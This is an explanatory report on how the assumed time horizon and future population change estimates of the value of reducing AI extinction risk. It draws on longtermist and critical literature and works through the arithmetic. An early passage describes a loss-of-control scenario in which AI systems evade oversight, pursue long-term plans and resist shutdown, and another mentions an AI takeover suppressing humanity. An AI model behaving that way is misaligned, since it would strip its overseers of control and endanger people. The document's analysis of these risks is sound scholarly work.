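# How much future time to assume when estimating long-run risks from AI

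## What does the time horizon decide in an estimate of AI risk?

An estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) combines the probability that AI causes some catastrophe with a judgement of how much the catastrophe would destroy. The time horizon is part of that judgement. It is the span of future time whose gains and losses the estimate counts. Someone who counts only the people now alive will put the loss from human extinction at about eight billion lives. Someone who agrees with them on every fact about AI, but also counts the people who might have lived on Earth over the next billion years, can arrive at a loss more than a million times as large.

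Public argument mostly concerns the probability. One much-discussed scenario is a loss of human control, in which AI systems evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts' views on its likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts expert judgement at 1% to 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI far more capable than humans, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, cited by Axios, puts his own figure at about 99%. These figures differ by up to a factor of roughly 100, but the choice of horizon can change the other half of the estimate, how much would be lost, by far more.

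### Three meanings of "horizon"

A horizon can mean the period in which a catastrophe might happen. In October 2026, NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reported that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. The ten years limit when extinction might happen but not how much loss it would cause, since extinction in 2034 would also prevent anyone from living in 2134 or any other later year in which people would otherwise have lived.

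Here, "time horizon" means how far into the future an estimate counts the losses from a catastrophe, which is separate from when the catastrophe happens. For example, someone who expects it within a decade can count only the people it kills, while someone who expects it in eighty years can count a billion years of future lives that it prevents.

People also use "horizon" to mean how far ahead anyone can predict what difference a choice will make. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that effects on the very distant future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects should settle most choices, however much the distant future matters. Greaves and MacAskill call a version of this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for some decisions but reject it for human extinction, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

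The exception matters a good deal for AI. Nobody can predict how an AI law passed this year will affect wages in 2300, but if humanity dies out in 2034, nobody will earn wages in 2300. It is still hard to predict whether humanity would have lasted until 2300 had it survived 2034, and in what condition. So using a long horizon for losses requires some view about how likely people are to reach the far future, but not detailed knowledge of it.

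### The kinds of risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out and leaves no descendants. Writers on the subject use "descendants" broadly. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a species that changed itself beyond biological recognition would not count as extinct for that reason alone.

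Existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. Bostrom sorts such outcomes into four classes: humanity goes extinct early, survives without ever developing most of the technology that is possible, develops that technology but uses it to build something irreparably bad, or builds something good and later ruins it. An AI takeover could belong to more than one class, since a system that seized power might eliminate human beings or permanently suppress them.

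People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios points out that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore mean different outcomes.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in early or premature extinction. Calling extinction premature compares it with how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Any estimate of how bad extinction in this century would be therefore includes an assumption about the length of the future, even if nobody states it.

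Two more terms concern how risk builds up over time. Period risk is the probability of extinction in one year or one century, given survival up to its start. Cumulative risk is the probability of extinction at any time over a long run of such periods. If the period risk r is the same in each of n centuries, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, and the cumulative risk is what remains:

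cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A risk of 1% per century gives a cumulative risk of about 10% over ten centuries and about 63% over a hundred. Both figures assume the same risk per century, but reducing the first by one percentage point is a very different achievement from reducing the second by one point.

### How time enters the sum

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, gives a compact formula for putting these pieces together. (Bibliographies also list the paper under the name Tom Adamczewski.) It divides the future into periods, for instance centuries, and adds up what each contributes:

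V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

Here V is the expected value of the future, and the sum runs over every period t. P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches period t. N(t) is the number of beings alive in that period if humanity reaches it, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during the period. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a period worth 100 units that humanity has a 30% chance of reaching contributes 30 units to V.

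The formula separates outcomes that the term "existential risk" groups together. Extinction sets the population to zero for good, so a higher risk of it lowers P(t) for every later period. A stable worldwide tyranny does not change P(t) but lowers Q(t), perhaps below zero. Never settling space keeps N(t) small. The formula assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of well-being over everyone who lives, which many people reject. It also assumes that population and quality of life are independent of each other across possible futures. Sittler himself doubts this, because advanced technology might raise both.

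A more familiar way to handle a long future is to choose a cut-off date, count everything before it and ignore everything after. In the formula, this sets P(t) to 1 up to that date and to 0 afterwards. The cut-off is a crude substitute for a survival probability that declines gradually, since nobody believes humanity is certain to survive until a particular date and then certain to perish.

*Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) shows why the gradual version is the right one when the end date is unknown. Society might end after period 0, period 1, period 2 and so on, each with some probability. The total value in each case is the sum of the values of all periods up to the end, and the expected total is the average of these sums, weighted by their probabilities. The value of period 0 appears in every sum, so it counts in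 full. The value of each later period appears only in the sums where society gets that far, so it counts in proportion to the chance of getting that far. P(t) therefore already accounts for uncertainty about the end date, and no further cut-off is needed.

Suppose humanity has an even chance of lasting 10 centuries or 1,000, and every century is equally valuable. The first 10 centuries count in full and the next 990 count at half weight, so the expected total is 505 centuries. A cut-off at 10 centuries omits 98% of that total, and one at 1,000 nearly doubles it. A cut-off at exactly 505 gives the correct total, but finding it requires working out P(t) first, and it would be wrong if later centuries held more people than earlier ones.

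Some people choose a cut-off for other reasons, such as the belief that later lives matter less or that present choices make no foreseeable difference after a few generations. Both are serious positions, but the first is a claim about value and the second is about foresight, and readers can't tell from a date alone which one the cut-off is based on.

### The standard example

The standard example throughout is an imaginary measure, perhaps a mix of regulation and technical research, that lowers the chance that AI causes human extinction this century from 5% to 4%. These figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not anyone's estimate of what a real measure would achieve. Still, the 5% starting point is not outlandish. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, though that was for existential risk from human-level machine intelligence, which is broader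 than extinction and was not limited to this century.

The fall from 5% to 4% is one percentage point in absolute terms and one fifth in relative terms. Thorstad (2023) warns in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people switch between these two measures. The absolute change, 0.01, is the number to multiply by the lives at stake.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If only people alive today count, the measure would save 82 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 8.2 billion), because it would add a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. This is roughly an upper limit, since it assumes that the catastrophe would come soon. If it came in the 2090s, most of the people alive in 2026 would already have died of other causes. The date of the catastrophe so matters much more to someone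 who counts only present lives than to someone who counts a long future.

An estimate can also include future people. One common figure is 10¹⁶ future lives, which Bostrom gets from a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. One percentage point of that is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion lives. With the same measure and the same probability, the expected benefit is about 1.2 million times larger.

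Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows the same shift. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the war with survivors. They are right if only people alive today count, because the first war kills about 8.1 billion people and the deaths of the remaining 1% add 82 million. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants might go on for a billion years. If the count includes 10¹⁶ future lives, the deaths of the last 1% account for nearly all of the loss, since those lives depend on the survivors.

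### Longtermism, and the worry about inflated figures

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism, roughly, as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from perhaps a hundred years onwards.

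These views are persuasive largely because of figures such as 10¹⁴, which critics think are badly inflated. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this claim is misleading, though not strictly false, because it concerns cumulative risk over the whole billion years. People today can affect the period risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they can do little about the risk a million centuries from now. He concludes that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are "inflated by many orders of magnitude". He accepts, for the sake of argument, that additional good lives add value, so his conclusion doesn't depend on caring less about future people.

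The standard example has the same problem. Sittler, following the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a "trivial model" in which the value of the future equals the value of humanity's full potential multiplied by the chance of never failing to reach it. Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by 0.01 uses this model. The result would be correct if the measure raised the chance of the entire billion-year future by one percentage point, but the measure lowers only the risk from AI in one century. It doesn't change the background risk, which is the extinction risk from all other causes, or the risks that arise in later centuries. The trivial model also assigns no value to a future in which humanity lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out.

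This seems right as arithmetic, since getting from "5% to 4% this century" to 10¹⁴ lives requires a further claim about all the centuries that follow. The time-of-perils hypothesis is one such claim. It holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If that is true, most of the 10¹⁴ might remain after Thorstad's corrections. His corrections do not refute the hypothesis, because he largely sets it aside in this paper.

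The figure of 82 million depends on hardly any assumptions about the distant future, while the figure of 10¹⁴ depends on several. Assuming a shorter future or a more cautious ethics would give numbers between the two. The rest of this report examines which assumptions justify which figure.

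## How long could humanity last, and how many people could live?

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes humanity lasts a billion years, roughly how long Earth will stay habitable for people. Writers on the long-term future also use benchmarks ranging from under a hundred thousand years to ten trillion years.

### From mammal species to the last stars

One way to guess how long a species will last is to see how long similar species have lasted. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published extinction rates for mammals. The highest is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (one species-year is one species existing for one year). At that rate, species last about 560,000 years on average. A lower estimate from fossils, 0.4, gives an average of 2.5 million years. For hominins, the group that contains humans and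 their extinct relatives, the typical lifespan of a species is about 970,000 years.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. This figure subtracts the time that humans have already existed, which may be too pessimistic. Fossils suggest that a species' risk of extinction stays roughly constant over time. If so, a species that is 300,000 years old can expect as long a future as one that has just appeared, and humanity would have another half a million years or more at the typical mammal extinction rate.

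Greaves and MacAskill argue, though, that technology and wide geographical spread make humans much harder to wipe out than a typical mammal species. The rate of mass extinctions, which kill species everywhere at once, may therefore be a better guide to how long humanity could last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Only five were major, about one every 100 million years.

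The next limit is how long Earth stays habitable, because the Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make the planet too hot. Greaves and MacAskill put this limit at about one billion years for humans. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, give several billion years for animals in general and add that humans may have adapted or moved elsewhere by then.

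People who leave Earth could rely on the Sun for about five billion more years of steady burning, and new stars will keep forming elsewhere for about ten trillion years. Even that is not a hard limit, because stars will still shine after star formation ends, and a civilisation might find other sources of energy (Newberry 2021, *How many lives does the future hold?*).

### The natural extinction rate

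The most direct evidence about humans is that *Homo sapiens* has already survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this to limit the annual probability of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has yet identified. They assume a constant annual rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving for t years

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

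where e is about 2.718. They then work out how probable a 200,000-year record would be at different rates. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of such a record would be about one in a million, so they rule out any higher rate almost completely. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they reject higher rates with only modest confidence. Starting the clock two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, moves the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

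A constant extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would give humanity an average of 87,000 more years. This is a minimum for natural causes alone, not a forecast, because 1 in 87,000 is an upper bound and the true risk is probably lower. Newberry adopts one million years as a reasonable estimate of humanity's natural lifespan.

Survivorship bias could make these bounds too low. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can do this calculation, so it will always find a record of survival, however dangerous its world has been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection by adding a step to the model, such as the arrival of language or science, that turns early humans into people who can study their own past. In the simplest version, where this step has the same chance of happening each year, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two even if the step would normally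 take billions of years.

The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the species that develop science are those that do so early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to develop. Nearly all species die out before they can study fossils, and the exceptions develop science after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find a record of about 1,000 years, far less than 200,000.

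The objection works only if science cannot come early. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would find that it had survived at least that long, and the length of the human record would carry almost no information about risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed timetable is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Variation within one species is fairly weak evidence about how early science could have come. But the extinction rates of other mammals also fall below the bound, and those rates don't depend on whether human scientists evolved.

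The more serious limit is that the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or AI. It may also miss some natural disasters that modern conditions make worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a disease that once would have killed a few isolated groups can now travel by air. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but they calculate that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk of extinction from natural disease by at least 14, and perhaps by 870, for it to reach 1 in 1,000 each year.

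### How the head-counts get their zeros

The number of future people is the number of centuries multiplied by the number of lives in each. If people live for about a hundred years, the number of lives per century is the same as the population at any one time. Bostrom assumes a billion years, or 10⁷ centuries, and a population of 10⁹, which gives 10¹⁶ lives. His estimate is cautious about population, which he puts at about an eighth of today's, but not about time, because a billion years is about the longest that Earth allows.

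Newberry assumes a steady population of 11 billion, the level that the United Nations (UN) in 2019 projected for 2100, for one million years, which gives about 10¹⁴ lives. This is about one hundredth of Bostrom's total, because the population is about ten times larger but the future is a thousand times shorter. Newberry considers 11 billion low, since almost all published estimates of how many people Earth can support are above 4 billion and some reach hundreds of billions.

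The table gives Bostrom's Earth-bound count, followed by Newberry's rounded figures for larger and larger futures.

| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth for a million years | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
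| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Newberry's estimate of how many people could live has thirteen more zeros if humanity settles the Solar System than if it stays on Earth. Nine of them come from the extra energy available. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, and Newberry assumes that the population could grow in proportion. The other four come from lasting longer. He supposes that such a civilisation would survive for between one million and five billion years, takes about 2.5 billion as the average, and rounds up.

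The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, which should raise the number of lives per century by a factor of 10¹¹, to 10³⁰. Newberry gives 10²⁵, apparently by mistake, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat his figure. Newberry calls his report a working draft that likely contains errors. The 100,000-fold difference matters little to the argument, because the total is enormous either way.

Newberry estimates that if computers can run conscious minds, sunlight could support about ten thousand times as many digital people as biological ones. The estimate assumes that each digital mind would need about as much power as a human brain, roughly 20 watts, and that 1% of the available sunlight could go to running them. Counting these minds as lives also assumes that they matter morally.

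Bostrom's largest figures come from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Newberry reports them, at least 10³⁵ human lives could exist within known physical limits, or 10⁵⁸ with digital minds. Including digital minds multiplies Bostrom's estimate by 10²³, compared with 10⁴ for Newberry's, partly because Bostrom assumes only a billion biological people per star system, while Newberry assumes 10¹⁹. The rest of the difference presumably comes from more efficient computing or from using more of each star's energy.

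Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ lives as their main estimate. This is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't match any row in the table. A 0.1% chance of filling the Solar System would be enough to produce it, and a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to produce their low estimate of 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

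### Why there may be far fewer people

All these counts assume that humanity will grow to the largest population it can support. Thorstad objects that population growth no longer works this way. For most of history the food supply limited population, and when the economy grew, people had more children until incomes fell back towards subsistence. Industrialisation ended this pattern. Existing technology could support far more than eight billion people, yet births per woman have fallen worldwide from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3. In 2022 the figure was 1.3 in Italy and 1.8 in the United States, both below the replacement level of slightly more than two.

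In 2024, the UN projected a population of 10.3 billion in 2100 but only 1.84 births per woman, according to *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025). A population with that birth rate cannot stay level for long, let alone for Newberry's million years.

Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, follow the population decline to its end, assuming that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and stays there. Thorstad reports that, on this assumption, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about four fifths as large as the one before, and a series that shrinks by a fifth at each step adds up to five times its first term. About four billion people are now under 30. If the next generation is that size, it and all its descendants will total about 20 billion people.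 At 1.8 births per woman, the total is only about 30 billion.

Thirty billion future lives is less than a three-thousandth of Newberry's Earth-bound count. In the standard example, one percentage point corresponds to 300 million future lives and 82 million present ones. Future people would still make up most of the benefit, but they would outnumber present people by about four to one, compared with over a million to one using Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

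Thorstad considers the argument that groups with many children will make up a growing share of the population and eventually reverse the decline in fertility. He replies that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, that children often don't share their parents' attitude to family size, and that the process would take many centuries. He also doubts that technology will help much, since washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline.

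These are good reasons to expect low fertility in 2100 and probably in 2200, but they are weaker over the very long run. According to Population Connection's *Population collapse?*, the decline in Spears's projections extends over 2,000 years. That gives high-fertility groups time to change the trend, even if they need many centuries to do it. Holding the birth rate steady in a forecast for two millennia is like predicting the family sizes of 2026 in the year 26, which nobody could have done.

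In some models, humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light and fills each region as it arrives, but Thorstad thinks settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet until it became crowded. If that took a thousand years and the next star were five light-years away, the frontier would move at only half a percent of the speed of light. This is 20 times slower, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, the settled region at any given date would be about 8,000 times smaller.

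Two recent forecasts are much bleaker. In one, *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* (2025), Henry Gee expects extinction within 10,000 years. Swanson and Tayman list his reasons, which include falling birth rates, low genetic diversity, climate change, dependence on a few food crops and the disappearance of every other hominin. These are mostly reasons to expect decline, and it is hard to get a date from them. The disappearance of other hominins is poor evidence for extinction within 10,000 years, since they typically lasted far longer. Natural causes alone are also unlikely to bring extinction so soon, since even at the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance over 10,000 years is about 11%.

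Swanson and Tayman themselves project that humanity will die out in 2394. They find that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assume that it keeps falling by 7.5% every five years while death rates at each age stay the same. World population then drops to 2.8 billion in 2124, 363 million in 2174, 1,694 in 2324 and zero in 2394.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is very hard to believe. The projection repeats a single five-year change, from a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, for centuries. By 2124 the ratio would be about a fifth of its present level, equivalent to roughly half a child per woman. By 2224 there would be about one child for every ten women. Swanson and Tayman give no reason why people who want children would stop having them, and they acknowledge that the projection makes no allowance for uncertainty.

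They defend the extrapolation by saying that countries with low fertility are unlikely to return to replacement level. This may well be true, but fertility can stay below replacement without falling forever. If it settles at 1.66, the population decline takes around 2,000 years. Extinction in 2394 requires fertility to keep falling towards zero. The calculation shows how quickly a constant percentage decline compounds, but it gives little reason to expect extinction on that date.

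### Possible lives and expected lives

Most of the totals in the table are possible in the sense that no known physical law rules them out. An expected total is an average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ would be the expected total only if humanity were certain to last a billion years with a billion people, or if better and worse futures averaged out to the same figure.

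The expected future can also be far larger than the median future, which humanity is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Greaves and MacAskill stress that a small chance of a vast future can raise the expected number of lives much more than a large chance of no future lowers it. A 50% chance that no more people will ever live only halves the expected number. But if someone who had been sure of 10 billion lives per century for a million years now sees a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, their expected number rises by a factor of about 100.

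Newberry applies this to an imaginary sceptic who gives humanity a 1-in-10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of going further. He reports an expected total of 10²⁸ lives, but his own inputs give about 10²³, which is still a billion times his count for a humanity that stays on Earth.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the fertility projections. Suppose someone is 99% confident that 30 billion more people will be born and assigns the remaining 1% to Newberry's 10¹⁴. The median is 30 billion, but the expected number is about a trillion, nearly all of it from the 1%. If they give the longer future a one-in-a-million chance instead, it adds only 100 million lives, and the expected number is close to 30 billion. The limits set by the Earth and the Sun are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which probability is right.

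## How much does a steady risk of extinction shorten the future?

The Earth and the Sun limit how long humanity could last, but its expected lifespan also depends on the risk of extinction in each century. The simplest assumption is that this risk never changes. Even a modest risk then makes a billion-year future very unlikely, because humanity would have to survive that risk in each of ten million centuries.

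### The Simple Model

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, used a model of this kind to examine the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. In his model the value came out as "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler developed the model further, and Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) calls it the Simple Model. It has three assumptions:

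- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- The risk of extinction, r, is the same in every century.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

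V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If S is the endless sum in square brackets, multiplying it by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, 1 − r. So (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r), which rearranges to rS = 1 − r, and therefore S = (1 − r)/r.

| Risk per century | Expected future, in centuries | Centuries until the chance of survival falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3 |
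| 5% | 19 | 14 |
| 1% | 99 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 6,900 |

An expected future of a billion years would require an extinction risk of only one in ten million per century. Sittler points out that at a risk of 1% per century, half of the expected duration comes from the first 69 centuries. Unless the risk is extremely low, the long-term future in this model means thousands or perhaps hundreds of thousands of years.

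### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

Suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries as it was. If humanity survives this century, it has gained one century and can expect (1 − r)/r more, which makes 1/r in total. The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Its value is the extra chance multiplied by what survival is worth:

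fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether r is 20% or 2%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

Halving a 20% risk of extinction this century adds ten times as much to humanity's chance of survival as halving a 2% risk. But if the risk stays the same in later centuries, the future that follows is only a tenth as long. The expected gain is therefore half a century in both cases, even though the 20% risk looks much more urgent. Ord, whom Sittler quotes, says there is "no sweet spot between these extremes". He doesn't think this makes the work worthless. Halving the risk might require people to give up new technologies or accept much more surveillance, and he considers half a century of civilisation about the right size of benefit for such an effort.

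In the standard example, the measure cuts a 5% risk by one fifth, to 4%, which raises the expected future from 19 centuries (0.95/0.05) to 19.2 (0.96/0.05). At 8.2 billion lives per century, the extra 20 years amount to about 1.6 billion lives, or 20 times the 82 million when counting only present people. With Bostrom's population of one billion, they amount to 200 million lives. The trivial model's figure of 10¹⁴ lives is 500,000 times that 200 million.

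Thorstad also considers measures that cut this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting it by one point is worth 0.01/r centuries, where r is the steady risk per century. That is one century if the steady risk is 1%, 0.2 centuries if it is 5%, and 0.05 centuries, or five years, if it is 20%. So the higher people think the risk is, the less they should value removing one point of it. Thorstad calls the belief that risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and he argues that it weakens the case for reducing risk, though most people expect the opposite.

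The r in 0.01/r is the risk in *later* centuries, so someone who expects a 20% risk this century and very little afterwards can still place a high value on reducing this century's risk by one percentage point. Thorstad's argument applies to people who expect the danger to continue, and he challenges the others to explain why it should fall. The argument also doesn't reduce the benefit to people alive today, and he accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for that benefit alone.

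### Growing value and lasting cuts

The limit of one century holds only if every century has the same value. Future centuries may hold more people, or people with better lives, so Thorstad tries several patterns of growth. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is 10 times as valuable as the first, the measure in the standard example is worth 4 of today's centuries. It is worth 156 if value grows with the square of time, and about 9,100 if value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions.

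These figures fall quickly as the risk rises. Cutting a steady 20% risk by one fifth is worth 1, 9 and 121 centuries under the same three patterns. Thorstad is also sceptical of fast growth, partly because of the fertility projections, and notes that expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), replies that even a civilisation certain to end after 10,000 years could produce enormous value, for example by creating many happy digital minds. Thorstad's own figures in *Three mistakes* give this reply some support. Assuming a 20% risk per century lowers Newberry's expected number of lives in a settled Solar System from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁹, which is still thousands of times Bostrom's count for a billion years on Earth.

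However, the recalculation assumes that the Solar System is full from the start. Suppose instead that it takes 10,000 years to fill and then holds Newberry's 10¹⁹ lives per century. With a steady risk of 5% per century, humanity has about a 0.6% chance of surviving that long, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds roughly 10¹⁶ expected lives from the settled period. With a steady risk of 20%, the chance of surviving that long is about one in five billion, and the same reduction adds only about 100 million. So a constant risk doesn't always make the expected future small. At 5%, the expected number of future lives can still be vast if space settlement has a reasonable chance of happening, while at 20% settlement would also need to happen much sooner.

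A measure might also reduce risk in later centuries. If it lowered the risk from 5% to 4% in every century, the expected future would grow from 19 centuries to 24, which is 25 times the gain from the same cut in this century alone. High risk limits this benefit too. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by one tenth in every century adds only five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths adds 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could keep risk down for millions of years. Ord is more hopeful about lasting effects, and suggests that arms control lessons from nuclear weapons might help with later dangers.

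### One century's risk and the risk over all centuries

The first of three mistakes Thorstad identifies is confusing period risk with cumulative risk, which he finds in Bostrom's claim about a change of a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. He calculates that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.6 in a million (the exact figure is nearer 1.8). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A change that sounds tiny would therefore require people to reduce the risk by that factor and keep it there for ten million centuries.

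Under the Simple Model, with a steady risk of 5% per century and Bostrom's population of a billion, a measure would have to cut this century's risk by half a percentage point to save 100 million lives in expectation. That is 500,000 times the cut Bostrom describes for the same benefit.

The standard example, a cut of one percentage point in this century's extinction risk, likewise has much less effect on the chance of surviving a long period. If the risk is 5% in every century, humanity has a 0.592% chance of surviving the next 100 centuries. Lowering this century's risk to 4% raises that chance to 0.598%, a gain of about 0.006 percentage points.

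### Risks from other causes

The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk. If pandemics, wars and other causes added 15 percentage points to the 5% risk from AI in every century, the total would be 20% per century. Removing one point of AI risk this century would then add five years to humanity's expected future, compared with 20 years if AI were the only risk.

Thorstad shows how much this matters in practice by recalculating a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its original level. They assumed that such an extinction would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life, because a population of ten billion would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. They estimated the biological risk in three ways and divided the programme's cost by the expected years of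 life saved.

The table uses their middle estimate of the risk, 5 to 14 biological extinctions per 100,000 centuries. Thorstad first adds background risk while still assuming that the programme reduces biological risk in every future century. He then limits the programme's effect to this century.

| Total extinction risk per century | Centuries in which the programme works | Dollars per year of life saved |
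|---|---|---|
| Not included (original estimate) | – | 18 to 50 |
| 20% | All | 7,100 to 20,000 |
| 20% | This one | 35,000 to 100,000 |
| 1% | All | 18 to 50 |
| 1% | This one | 1,800 to 5,000 |

If the programme works in every century, adding a 1% background risk of extinction per century leaves the original estimate unchanged, by coincidence. The programme would work for about 100 expected centuries, and its effect in each would protect about 100 more. Multiplying these gives about 10,000 centuries, or the million years in the original estimate.

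Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme is easily worthwhile by their standard when the total risk is 1% and doubtful when it is 20%. Thorstad also compares it with the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about 100 dollars. By that standard, it is not worthwhile at either level of risk if it works only in this century. The 250 billion dollars and the 1% cut are illustrative numbers, so the recalculation is better evidence of how background risk affects the result than of whether any real biosecurity programme is worth funding.

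Bentham's Bulldog accepts that background risk lowers the value of preventing any one catastrophe, but thinks there is a real chance that advanced AI will one day remove nearly all of that risk. This is a reason not to assume a constant risk, but it doesn't show an error in Thorstad's arithmetic. One commenter replied that the argument also makes the case for reducing AI risk depend on AI being powerful enough to protect humanity from all other threats.

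### Catastrophes that leave survivors

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, objects that most catastrophes people worry about would not kill everyone. A nuclear war might destroy civilisation and still leave survivors whose descendants live for a very long time. Even if humanity died out, other species would probably remain, and human choices can affect them for thousands of years.

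The number that goes into the model should be the risk of human extinction, but only one of the high estimates that Thorstad cites is for extinction. It is a median of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Ord's one in six is for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% is for the collapse of civilisation. If half of a 20% existential risk came from catastrophes that leave survivors, the extinction risk would be 10% and the expected future would be nine centuries instead of four.

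Thorstad replies that the value left after such a catastrophe may be comparatively small, and that his conclusions can be read as covering extinction only. The first reply is reasonable for a permanent collapse, but not for a nuclear war from which people recover, since later centuries might be as good as any others. It also leaves unresolved the case of an AI system that keeps people alive under permanent oppression. If their lives were bad enough, preventing that outcome could be worth more than preventing extinction, but the Simple Model doesn't include it.

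### An estimate of 8,200 years

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, applies similar reasoning to the actual future and estimates that 8,200 more years and about a trillion more people are to come. The "discount rate" in its title is the yearly chance of catastrophe. The essay gives future lives full moral weight and discounts them only because they may never exist.

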